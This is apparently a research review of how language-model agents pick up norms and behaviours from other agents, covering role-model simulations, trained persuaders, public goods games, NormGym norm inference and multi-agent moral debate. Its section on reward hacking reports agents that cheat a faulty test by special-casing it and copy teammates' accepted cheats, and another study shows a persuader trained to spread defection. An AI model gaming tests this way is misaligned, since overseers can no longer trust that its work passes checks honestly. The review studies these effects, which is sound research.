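| Yuri succeeds through special gifts | −0.59 | 0.63 | −0.71 | −0.21 |
| No daily reflection on Yuri | −0.62 | 0.68 | −0.61 | −0.06 |

The selfish followers hardly changed when Yuri's cooperation failed, so they seem to have been copying behaviour that succeeded. That is a sensible strategy for a selfish agent and doesn't require new values. The prosocial followers improved in every version, but their prompts already described them as caring about relatives, allies or everyone. Their low starting scores didn't fit those descriptions, so some of the rise may just have been their behaviour coming to match their prompts. Yuri still made a difference, because both types improved much less in runs without a role model.

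In another version, Yuri turned selfish on day 15 and announced that cooperation was for fools. Both groups' scores dropped immediately. The prosocial followers' scores stayed above zero and began to recover. The selfish followers exploited others more, and their scores were below zero for most of the remaining days. Liao and colleagues credit the prosocial followers with "moral inertia". But the prompt for the most moral type forbade robbery in any situation, and that instruction remained after Yuri changed. When a selfish rival, Warlord Korg, competed with Yuri from the start, both groups ended with lower scores than under Yuri alone.

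A role model didn't need to do anything special. In a version without Yuri, the researchers told the tribe that a prophecy had singled out one ordinary follower. The others' ratings of one such follower rose from about 7 out of 10 to more than 9.5, and a selfish agent's value score rose from −0.6 to 3.2. That increase in value score is much larger than the average change Yuri produced, but it comes from a single agent.

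### Persuasion by one trained agent

Yuri influenced the followers mainly through reports of what he did. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to argue. Cooperation spread from the trained agent to ordinary ones through conversation, a result they call "Alignment Propagation".

The main experiment used a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, team members speak in turn and then vote on whether the team should cooperate. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count three, five and ten times as much, which makes defecting more tempting.

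To train the persuader, the researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, produce arguments for cooperation in simulated games. They discarded arguments based on retaliation and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on those that appealed to everyone's welfare. A team of ordinary Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with the trained agent raised this to 62.2%, in stories that the agent had not seen in training. The trained agent had only one vote, so it needed at least two others to agree.

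Hsing and colleagues then let the trained agents announce how they would vote but not argue. In a separate test, they replaced all the trained agents with ordinary ones once teams were cooperating steadily.

| Trained agents in a team of five | Cooperation when they can argue | Cooperation when they can only announce a vote | Steady teams before removal | Steady teams after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
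| 1 | 62% | 38% | 92.6% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% | 98.1% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% | 100% | 82.5% |

A single trained agent raised cooperation mostly through its arguments, though about a third of the rise remained without them. Much of the cooperation continued after the persuaders had gone. It lasted best in stories about a pandemic or AI safety, where the remaining agents could easily think of reasons to cooperate, and faded more in an abstract version of the game.

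However, comparing the removal test with the 24.8% for ordinary teams exaggerates how much lasted. The test used teams that were already cooperating steadily, some of which may have been easy to persuade. The program also erased past arguments but kept telling the agents how the previous round had turned out, so an agent that saw its team cooperate could continue the pattern without having adopted a norm. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge this and say a proper test needs a fresh game.

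Persuasion was much less effective when agents could talk only in pairs. In a survival simulation, neutral agents completed a trade in 34.8% of their meetings with one another when no agents were trained, and in 38.2% when half the population was. The difference was larger late in the simulation, when the rate was 17.9% with none trained and 55.3% with half trained. The late rate was 30.0% with 40% trained, but with 20% trained it was 9.7%, lower than with none.

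The method can spread bad behaviour as well as good. When the researchers trained an agent to argue for defection and put it in a team of Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

### Planted altruists and the game with strangers

Hu and colleagues placed silent altruistic agents in some groups playing a public goods game, then tested the other agents without them. The game had ten players and ran for ten rounds, with wealth carried over between rounds. The altruists were simple programs that always gave everything they had, and each group contained none, one or two of them.

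The remaining players were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In half the groups they could see what each player gave, and in the rest they could see only the average. Half the groups were told that the game would end after ten rounds, while the rest were led to expect it to continue indefinitely. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 108 sessions and 972 language-model agents.

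Without altruists, agents in the baseline condition first gave about 55% of their wealth, and the share then fell by about 3.1 percentage points a round. Adding one altruist almost stopped the decline, and with two the share rose by about 1.2 points a round. Letting players see individual contributions also stopped the decline, even without altruists.

To find out why, Hu and colleagues had each agent predict what the others would give before it decided on its own contribution. They then split the contribution into three parts:

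$$c = A + (E - A) + (c - E)$$

Here $c$ is the share of its wealth that the agent gives, $A$ is the average share the others give, and $E$ is the agent's prediction of $A$. The first bracket is the error in that prediction. The researchers treat the second bracket as willingness to cooperate, and it is positive if the agent gives more than it expects from others.

With two altruists in the group, belief error was 5.0 points lower than with none, and willingness was 4.1 points lower. Agents were too pessimistic about the others and gave less relative to what they expected. Hu and colleagues conclude that the altruists provided a safety net, which let the other agents free-ride a little while the group looked more cooperative.

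A fall in the second bracket doesn't show that the altruists weakened anyone's morals, because the bracket can fall even when an agent's giving stays the same. Suppose every ordinary agent gives 55% and expects 55% from the others, so that both brackets are zero. Now replace two of an agent's nine partners with altruists. The others' average rises to 65%, because seven partners give 55% and two give 100%. If the agent now expects 60% and still gives 55%, both brackets equal −5 points. By this measure the agent has become more pessimistic and less willing to cooperate, although it gives exactly what it gave before.

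The test of internalisation placed each agent in a single round with "9 new strangers", none of them altruists. The agent had ten tokens and no record of contributions, and it kept only its final written summary of its beliefs. Agents that had spent ten rounds with altruists did not give significantly more than those that had not. Contributions varied much more by model. Gemini gave generously, DeepSeek gave about 4.1 tokens and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

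The one exception was GPT-4.1, which gave more to strangers after playing with two altruists in a group where everyone's contributions were visible. In the earlier rounds, the same condition had led it to give more than it expected from others. Hu and colleagues call this a "chameleon" effect and suggest that the model was seeking approval. They also say that it returned to self-interest once the scrutiny ended, which is hard to reconcile with its higher giving in the final test. The higher giving could be the one case in which a norm lasted. But the condition covered only six sessions, and with so many combinations to compare, one may stand out by chance.

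### Two readings of the same kind of evidence

Liao and colleagues conclude that a role model can change agents' values. Hu and colleagues, whose title refers to "the illusion of alignment", conclude that well-behaved peers produce little more than compliance. Some of the disagreement comes from how each team set up its agents.

Liao's prompts contributed heavily to the result. The set-up made Yuri important to the followers from the start and required them to rate him daily. At the end of each day, Liao prompted them to reflect and re-evaluate their "intrinsic values" for cooperation, sharing, exploitation and robbery. The program stored the new numbers and used them on later days. A language model that has just read about a successful, generous elder will probably write higher numbers for generosity, since the instructions seem to encourage this.

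The fall in exploitation and robbery is stronger evidence, because those actions had consequences in the simulation. Even so, selfish followers still exploited resources more often than prosocial ones at the end and hardly ever shared food, although the two groups' average scores were almost identical. If the scores measured the values that guided action, followers with the same score should have behaved more alike. Selfish followers' final scores also varied with the model, from 0.88 with GPT-4o to 0.36 with MiniMax-M2.5 and 0.24 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hsing and colleagues tested what happened when their persuaders left, but Liao and colleagues did not test this with Yuri.

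Hu's set-up made a lasting effect unlikely. The agents' weights didn't change over the ten rounds, so only a short summary could carry a norm into the new game. A summary that described the old group's generosity would be of little use among strangers. The agents may have failed to give more because the summaries were poor, not because the agents had learned nothing. Fine-tuning on a moral reward doesn't have this limitation because it changes the weights.

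A result that is not statistically significant also does not rule out a modest effect. The study had only 36 sessions at each level of altruists, split among three very different models. The 972 agents provide less information than 972 independent agents would, because copies of one model in the same session tend to behave alike.

An agent could also, arguably, have internalised the group's norm and still failed the test. Many people contribute to a common pot only if others do too. Someone with that norm could give generously in a generous group and cautiously to nine strangers without being inconsistent. Playing a single round also removed any chance of future benefit, so the test changed the incentive as well as the group members. Giving to strangers under those conditions is better evidence of a value, such as concern for other people's welfare, than of a norm specific to one group.

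Hu's conclusion is still the safer of the two, because his team removed the altruists and checked whether any effect remained. The experiment gives little evidence that ten rounds with altruists make a model generous elsewhere. It doesn't rule out that an agent would stay generous if it had better notes or a norm that clearly applied to strangers.

### Cheating spreads too

Agents that learn cooperation from the agents around them may learn misconduct as easily. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models, fixing the design and main analysis before each experiment.

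The agents wrote code for problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told them not to get round the tests and to report any task that could not be done properly. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

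In terms of norms, the label "accepted" worked like a public verdict on what the group permits. The written rule forbade cheating, but the checker rewarded it, and the agents mostly followed the checker, as an agent skilled at inferring what a community really enforces might do. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

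The verdict can't fully explain the copying, since so many agents copied a cheat that the group had punished. A cheat in the record also shows how to pass a test that honest code can't. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. Much of what looks like peer pressure may therefore be language models' ordinary tendency to continue from an example in the prompt.

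Warnings worked better before the cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted. A second warning almost eliminated cheating in the unlabelled case.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and never copied it, reporting the faulty test every time. This may not hold for other versions or tasks. Vaid notes that an earlier Opus model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a different study. That study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), also found that small models trained to cheat could pass the habit to stronger ones.

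Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing carried an "accepted" label. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. Larger groups may be no safer. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and reports that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size.

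### What lasts after the company has gone

Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record, and the cheating carried over. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

But both problems were in the same conversation, so the first cheat was still in the prompt. In a follow-up, a new agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. Of these new agents, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record, so the difference largely disappeared. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The carry-over seems to have depended much more on the old conversation than on any lasting change in the agent.

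This pair of experiments is a good model for testing internalisation because it varies how much of the past an agent can still read. Deleting all of an agent's text would prove little, since an agent with fixed weights must then behave as if nothing had happened. A more useful test would give the notes of an agent that lived among altruists to a fresh copy that never met them. If the copy behaved as the first agent did, the notes would be enough to explain the behaviour. The researchers could then rewrite the notes to contain only a rule, only a prediction about other players or only a reason for giving, and see which version made the copy generous.

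The test should also remove the altruists, the audience and the incentive to cooperate in separate steps. An agent could return to its old group after the altruists had left, then play where nobody could see its contribution, and finally play a last round with nothing to gain from cooperating. Control agents that had never met an altruist would go through the same steps, to show how generous the model was to begin with. An agent that gave more than the control agents in the first step but not the second would have learned to give more only when others could see it.

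None of these experiments trained a model on the records its group produced. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a record of accepted cheating could influence a new model's weights. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting misconduct. It is also an open question whether training on a record of generosity would cause lasting generosity.

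## Learning a hidden norm from sanctions

To distinguish inference from the copying in Vaid's experiments, researchers need a community whose rule a newcomer can't know beforehand but can infer from who gets punished. NormGym (Li and colleagues, November 2026) simulates such communities and is the most direct test so far of whether a language model can learn a norm from the agents around it.

### Two hundred steps in a café

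The newcomer enters a café drawn as a grid, where six to ten agents walk about in orange, green or blue shirts that mark their social group. A language model controls the newcomer and has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. At each step, the newcomer moves one cell or waits. It can break the community's norm, but if it does, a red cross visible to everyone appears on it for one step.

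Programs control the other agents. During the learning phase, all but one of them follow the norm, and the exception takes the shortest route to its goals, which gives the newcomer violations to watch. The newcomer's reward at each step is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 20\,\omega$$

where $\omega$ is 1 if the newcomer has just broken the norm and 0 otherwise. The task part pays 10 points for each goal, and takes away 0.1 for each step and 5 for causing a collision. A newcomer that reaches both goals in 30 steps without a violation therefore earns 17 points, and one that commits a single violation on the way earns −3. A test lasts at most 100 steps, so even the longest detour costs less than a violation. This reward doesn't train the language models, whose weights stay fixed. They only read about it in the prompt.

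The model can update its written guess at the norm, which Li and colleagues call its belief, at each of 200 learning steps. It can no longer revise the guess during the six test episodes that follow, three in the café and three in a building it has not seen, such as a bank or a library.

The main measure is joint success, which requires the newcomer to reach both goals without violating the norm. Li and colleagues arranged every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm, so a program that ignored the norm scored zero even though it reached its goals every time.

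Counting only violations would reward an agent for standing still, and some agents learned to do that. For comparison, the researchers trained small neural networks from scratch, a separate one for each norm, over a million steps. Without penalties, the simpler type of network completed every task in the café. With penalties for violations and collisions, it mostly learned to avoid moving. It waited on more than half its steps and its task score fell to 10.7%, while its joint success rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%.

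### Fifty arbitrary norms

The 50 norms belong to four families.

| Family | Number of norms | What they regulate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where an agent may go | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may move | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The shape of the queue | The queue runs two cells left from the counter, then straight back |
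| Allocation | 11 | Who may use a shared space | At most two agents may stand in the marked zone |

As with the taboo on the harmless berry, an agent can't infer these norms from what is useful or harmful. A model that joins the back of an ordinary queue might be recalling what it has read about queues. But it has presumably never read that customers in this café move only on even-numbered turns, so it has to learn that from what happens there.

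This makes success easier to interpret but may underestimate how well a model would do in a real community, because many real norms have a purpose that a newcomer can work out. For example, a newcomer to a care home who notices that residents are asleep can guess why the staff are whispering.

### Knowing, inferring and obeying

The table gives joint success in per cent. The columns for the four families cover the café only.

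| Model | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. They also scored low on the task alone, from 3% to about 50%, so they might have failed even without a norm to learn.

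In the last row, GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm and almost always followed it, so most of its failures in the other rows came from not having worked the norm out. Telling it the norm helped most for queues, where its score rose from 20.8% to 91.7%. Li and colleagues did not tell Opus or Gemini the norm, so it is less clear how much of their difficulty came from inferring it.

Models did almost as well in a new building as in the café, so they had learned something more general than a safe route through one room. However, the written belief made it easier to apply the rule in the new building, because it already put the rule into words.

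An agent that has learned a norm may not obey it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell distinguish normative competence from normative compliance. A competent agent can anticipate and avoid sanctions, while a compliant agent keeps to the community's rules even when it is unlikely to be punished. In the care home, a competent but non-compliant robot would leave the television alone while people were watching the channel, but would change it if no one could find out who had done it.

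The essay measures competence and compliance differently. An agent's competence depends on how close its results come, across many possible communities, to those of an agent that already knows the rules. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the norm is a rough version of this measure. Compliance depends on how many more punishable acts the agent commits than an agent following the community's established pattern, whether or not anyone punishes them. NormGym can't measure compliance in this sense, because every violation brings a penalty. The model is also told to comply in its tests, so a high score would show skill at following a norm under those conditions, but not whether the norm deserved to be followed.

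### How well people did

Li and colleagues report 88% joint success for people, based on the best performance on each norm rather than the average. They gave each of 50 participants two norms from a set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. If each attempt had only a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The typical participant may therefore have done no better than Claude Opus 5. The researchers wanted only to confirm that people could solve the tasks, and the figure supports that.

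The participants' reports of how they learned are more useful for comparison. Most said they had relied either on watching others or on both watching others and their own violations.

### The rule that 173 moves contradicted

The newcomer's beliefs about the norm improved most after it broke the norm itself, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw agents behaving acceptably. To measure this, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score each belief from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the true norm, and asked people to check a sample of the scores. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although these models kept committing violations that could have taught them more.

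In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six cells of anyone in another social group. The grid measures only 11 cells by 15, so this rule would forbid a large share of movement in a busy café. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that broke the supposed rule, and none of these moves received a red cross. The model revised its conclusion only when it was itself penalised at step 96.

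An agent that learns only from its own sanctions has particular trouble correcting a belief that is too strict. If an agent avoids a harmless act, it can't learn from its own experience that the act is harmless. It has to see others do it without consequences.

Part of this failure may come from how the researchers set up the agent's memory. According to their published prompts, the model received a written note whenever it was sanctioned, and its memory kept up to five of these sanctions after they had dropped out of its record of the last ten steps. When another agent was sanctioned, the model saw only a red cross in the current picture, and one step later it had no record of the cross unless it had mentioned it in its reasoning. Because of the ten-step limit, it could also look back on only about 30 of the 173 moves at a time. Thirty counterexamples should still have been enough to reject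 the belief, but to recognise them the model had to work out distances and shirt colours from earlier positions. Giving the model a written list of all sanctions, including those on other agents, would show how much of the problem was memory and how much was reasoning. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their much simpler agents a similar public record, and those agents did learn from sanctions on others.

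The beliefs also included many rules that were not part of the norm. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest joint success, often listed four or more rules. Of its rules, 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% repeated the task instructions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid, none of which the community required. Following extra restrictions like these may add only a few steps, so an agent can pass the test with a list that mixes the right rule with wrong ones, or by being so cautious that it rarely does anything forbidden. Joint success therefore probably overstates how often the models identified the norm.

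Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded only by imitating the other agents. They took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six norms. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade a particular door, and in one case it interpreted the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way. This is good evidence that the model could tell an enforced rule from a habit in some cases, though the researchers had chosen the norms on which it scored highest.

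### Training the ability to infer

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that can read images. They divided the library into 33 norms for training and 17 for testing, and trained a separate copy of the model on each family. The training tasks were to pick the norm from a list after reading a record of events, to choose a permitted move, and to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. The last version combined the second and third tasks.

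| Training task | Score on that task, before and after | Joint success on unseen norms | Task success on unseen norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choose a permitted move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judge another agent's move | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Moves and judgments together | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% | 44.1% |

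After training on moves alone, the model reached its goals almost as often as after the combined training, but it did so without a violation much less often. Practice at judging others may therefore have improved more than its navigation. But the numbers are small. In 51 café tests, three for each of the 17 norms, the model succeeded seven times (13.7%) after the combined training and once after training on moves alone.

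The trained versions of the model still hardly changed their beliefs after watching their neighbours behave acceptably or receive sanctions, probably because none of the training tasks required them to do so. Each example supplied a ready-made history and rewarded a single answer, such as a good move or a correct verdict. The model's written belief earned at most a small bonus for not being empty, whether or not it was right. In the full test, the model has to keep a guess over 200 steps and replace it when it notices evidence against it. Rewarding the model for improving its belief would train this more directly, and a larger model might also benefit more.

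### A community that answers with silence

Wynn and colleagues tested the same ability in conversation. Their newcomer, a small Gemma model, discusses difficult exam questions with two other agents, who share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm and otherwise reply "No response." The 48 norms include adding a musical-note symbol and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". A newcomer that follows the norm sees better reasoning and so can answer more questions correctly.

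A newcomer with only a memory of its past discussions mostly failed to follow the norms, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. They then added a second step, in which a model studied earlier conversations and edited the newcomer's messages. This helped with some norms more than others. Messages complied about 61% of the time when the norm called for inserting a symbol or fixed phrase, but only 17% of the time when it called for an exact number of words or other items. With one editing model, the newcomer followed a norm of opening messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but a norm of opening them with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. These two norms differ only in the invented word, so an agent that had grasped the rule should have followed both at similar rates.

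The researchers also gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. Editing models that followed the norm better also tended to copy the quirks more. In one case, the norm was to include a star, but the editing model concluded that messages must contain "velmish", one of the quirks. Preschool children copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback, so Wynn and colleagues introduced more demanding quirks, such as opening with a sonnet, and limited messages to 200 words. The models didn't become more selective. For the best of them, both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half.

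Some of this copying followed from the instructions. In the most successful editing method, the model was told to make a message "consistent with the communication patterns observed", which would include everyone's quirks. The "velmish" mistake is more informative, because there the model was asked for the smallest rule that would separate accepted messages from rejected ones.

Both sets of experiments found that models are better at reproducing what a community does than at using sanctions to work out which parts matter. The findings are not fully independent, because Hadfield worked on both sets and both use her theory of norms. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly ignored distractions in the café, while Wynn's models copied them. The experiments also used different models, instructions and sanctions. A red cross identifies the offender and the moment of the offence, whereas "No response." applies to a whole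 message. An agent could narrow down the cause of a missing reply by leaving out one feature at a time and seeing whether the other agents still replied.

Real groups tend to be less orderly than either setting. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) studies the problem in group chats, where scripted participants follow a hidden norm, create opportunities for the tested model to break it, and react when it does.

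### What the café leaves out

In NormGym, each community has one norm, which never changes, and every sanction is immediate, visible and correct. In a care home, a colleague might disapprove an hour later, or not at all, or for a reason that other staff don't share. Li and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications, most of which probably make the test easier than real life. They also tested models that were no longer the strongest available by December 2026. Claude Opus 5, for instance, is older than Opus 5.5, which refused to copy cheats in Vaid's experiments, so 55.3% may not be the limit of what current models can do.

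The newcomer also never has to sanction anyone. Hadfield and her co-authors consider sanctioning others part of belonging to a community, because norms weaken if members stop reacting to violations. An agent might learn to use the correct door but do nothing when others use the wrong one.

The café's other customers don't enforce anything either. The simulation draws the red cross, and the scripted agents follow the norm because their route-planning program excludes forbidden moves. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) propose a stricter definition: a regular pattern of behaviour is a norm only if members maintain it through their reactions to one another, and if similar communities could have settled on a different pattern. They would test the first condition by removing the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another and seeing whether the pattern disappears.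 In NormGym it would continue, because the scripted agents would keep avoiding the same moves. The newcomer can learn which acts the community classes as forbidden, but the community's members don't uphold that classification.

Anagnou and Salge also object that many experiments write a reason to care into a language model's prompt, which hides whatever reasons the model brings from its training. In NormGym, the newcomer learns from its prompt that a social norm may apply, that a red cross marks a violation, that each violation costs 20 points and that its goal is to infer the norm. Wynn's unaided newcomer had much less help. Its prompt encouraged it to restore the discussion if others avoided it, but didn't mention norms, which may be one reason it did so badly.

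A revealing variation would keep the red crosses but remove the points and the instruction to look for a norm. A model that still changed its behaviour after receiving a cross would be avoiding disapproval without being told to. The researchers could then hide the crosses during the test but still count violations. If the model kept using the permitted door, it would show compliance as the essay defines it.

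## Group discussion of moral dilemmas

Agents can influence one another's judgments as well as their conduct. Developers sometimes have several language models discuss a hard question before answering it. Researchers have given such groups moral dilemmas to see whether their verdicts differ from those of a model working alone. These discussions do not change the models' weights, so the studies are evidence about how agents judge together, but not about whether an agent has acquired a lasting value.

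### Harming one person to save others

People become more willing to sacrifice one person for many when they discuss a dilemma in a group. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether language models do the same, using a well-known set of dilemmas from the psychologist Joshua Greene. In one, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and has no legal way to stop it. In the personal version, the doctor considers poisoning the patient, and in the impersonal version, pressing a hospital override that will automatically end the patient's life.

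Six models rated harmful acts in moral dilemmas from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. After six rounds of discussion, each agent gave a private rating. After discussion, all six models found the harm more acceptable in the personal dilemmas, but their ratings did not change significantly in the impersonal ones.

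| Model | Estimated shift in groups | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

The last column gives the change in the odds that a rating falls above any given point on the scale. For example, if a model working alone rates the poisoning above 4, the neutral point, 20% of the time, a shift as large as Gemma's would raise that to 57%, and one as large as GPT-4.1's to 31%. GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of more than two.

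### Why people shift and why models do

Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami had earlier run a similar experiment on people. According to the highlights quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), the groups' joint verdicts became more utilitarian but the members' own judgments didn't change, so people had agreed to verdicts they did not necessarily accept. Group members also felt less stressed than people who decided alone, perhaps because they shared the responsibility.

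The models' private ratings did change, which looks more like persuasion. However, the prompt for the private rating contained the whole discussion, including everyone's earlier ratings, and a reminder that the agents' goal had been to reach a consensus. The prompt for a model working alone did not mention that goal.

Psychologists distinguish three changes that could make someone more willing to approve of a harmful act: caring more about consequences, caring less about norms, and becoming less reluctant to act. They separate these by varying whether acting or doing nothing has the better result, and which of the two breaks a norm. Psychologists using this method attribute the shift in human groups mainly to greater concern for consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues report that language models varied. In groups, Llama 3.3 favoured the greater overall good even when that broke a norm, while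 Qwen3 and QwQ became more inclined to approve of acting when it brought a benefit. GPT-4.1 gave more equal weight to everyone's welfare.

These profiles don't explain the main result very well. Gemma 3 supposedly became more utilitarian only when an action stayed within moral norms, yet it had the largest shift towards approving of direct harm. The profiles also changed between versions of the paper. The first version described GPT-4.1 as making exceptions to moral rules when the gain was large.

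One of the published discussions shows how far ratings can move without much new argument. In wartime, an enemy doctor plans to perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children. The parent may choose which child, but if the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. The first agent rated choosing one child at 2, although it had already mentioned the coercion and the chance to save the other child. The second agent gave a 3. The ratings then rose to 6, and the first agent's private rating was 7. The second agent introduced the main new idea, "moral resilience", when it moved to 5. After that, the agents mostly repeated each other's points and treated each increase as a sign of deeper understanding. If those points justified a 6 at the end, they would have justified it several rounds earlier.

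This is only one discussion, but Keshmirian and colleagues' analysis of the arguments is consistent with it. In people, an argument's emotional tone, abstractness and focus on harm can affect how utilitarian the listener becomes. The researchers found no such effect on the models.

The make-up of the group mattered more. Pairs of the same model shifted towards accepting harm by an estimated 0.29, while pairs of different models shifted away from it by 0.30. In another test, the researchers told some agents to reason from duty and others from consequences. Pairs of duty-minded agents became more utilitarian as they talked, while mixed pairs became less so. This may be because the instructions lost influence as the conversation grew longer, and the agents drifted back towards the model's usual position between the two theories.

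### Answering together or in turn

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used everyday quarrels rather than life-and-death choices. Its 1,000 cases came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose the cases on which commenters disagreed most. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers told the models to find the correct verdict and not to change it just to reach agreement.

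In the simultaneous version, two models answered without seeing each other's verdicts. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and both tried again, for up to four rounds. The table gives percentages of all 1,000 cases.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Changed their first verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% | 9.4% |
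| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

The debate ended as soon as the models agreed, so a model could change its verdict only after a disagreement. When Gemini and GPT-4.1 disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict about 89% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 1% of the time. Claude and Gemini were both flexible, and the figures imply that in at least 20% of all cases, both models changed their verdicts. Some of these pairs presumably agreed on a third verdict, while others may have swapped verdicts.

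Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in 66% of cases when they answered independently. In the turn-by-turn version, the second model saw the first one's verdict before answering. The two then agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. So GPT-4.1 often adopted a verdict it would not have reached alone, while seeing GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree.

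Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated these tendencies with a statistical model that gives each possible verdict $v$ a score:

$$s_v = b_v + \alpha\,x_v + \gamma_{\text{earlier}}\,n_v + \gamma_{\text{now}}\,m_v$$

A verdict with a higher score is more likely. The term $b_v$ covers the model's general preference for the verdict and how well the verdict suits the case. The term $x_v$ is 1 if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The count $n_v$ is how often the verdict appeared in earlier rounds, and $m_v$ is how often earlier speakers gave it in the current round. The next table shows the fitted weights as multipliers of the odds.

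| Model | It gave this verdict last round | Each appearance in earlier rounds | Each appearance in the current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

If GPT-4.1 would otherwise give a certain verdict 20% of the time, that rises to about 70% when one earlier speaker in the round has given it. Of the three models, GPT-4.1 was the most likely to adopt an earlier speaker's verdict when it hadn't yet answered, but the least likely to change its verdict afterward. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict about as rarely as GPT-4.1 in the same kind of debate, but an earlier speaker's verdict roughly halved the odds that it would give the same one.

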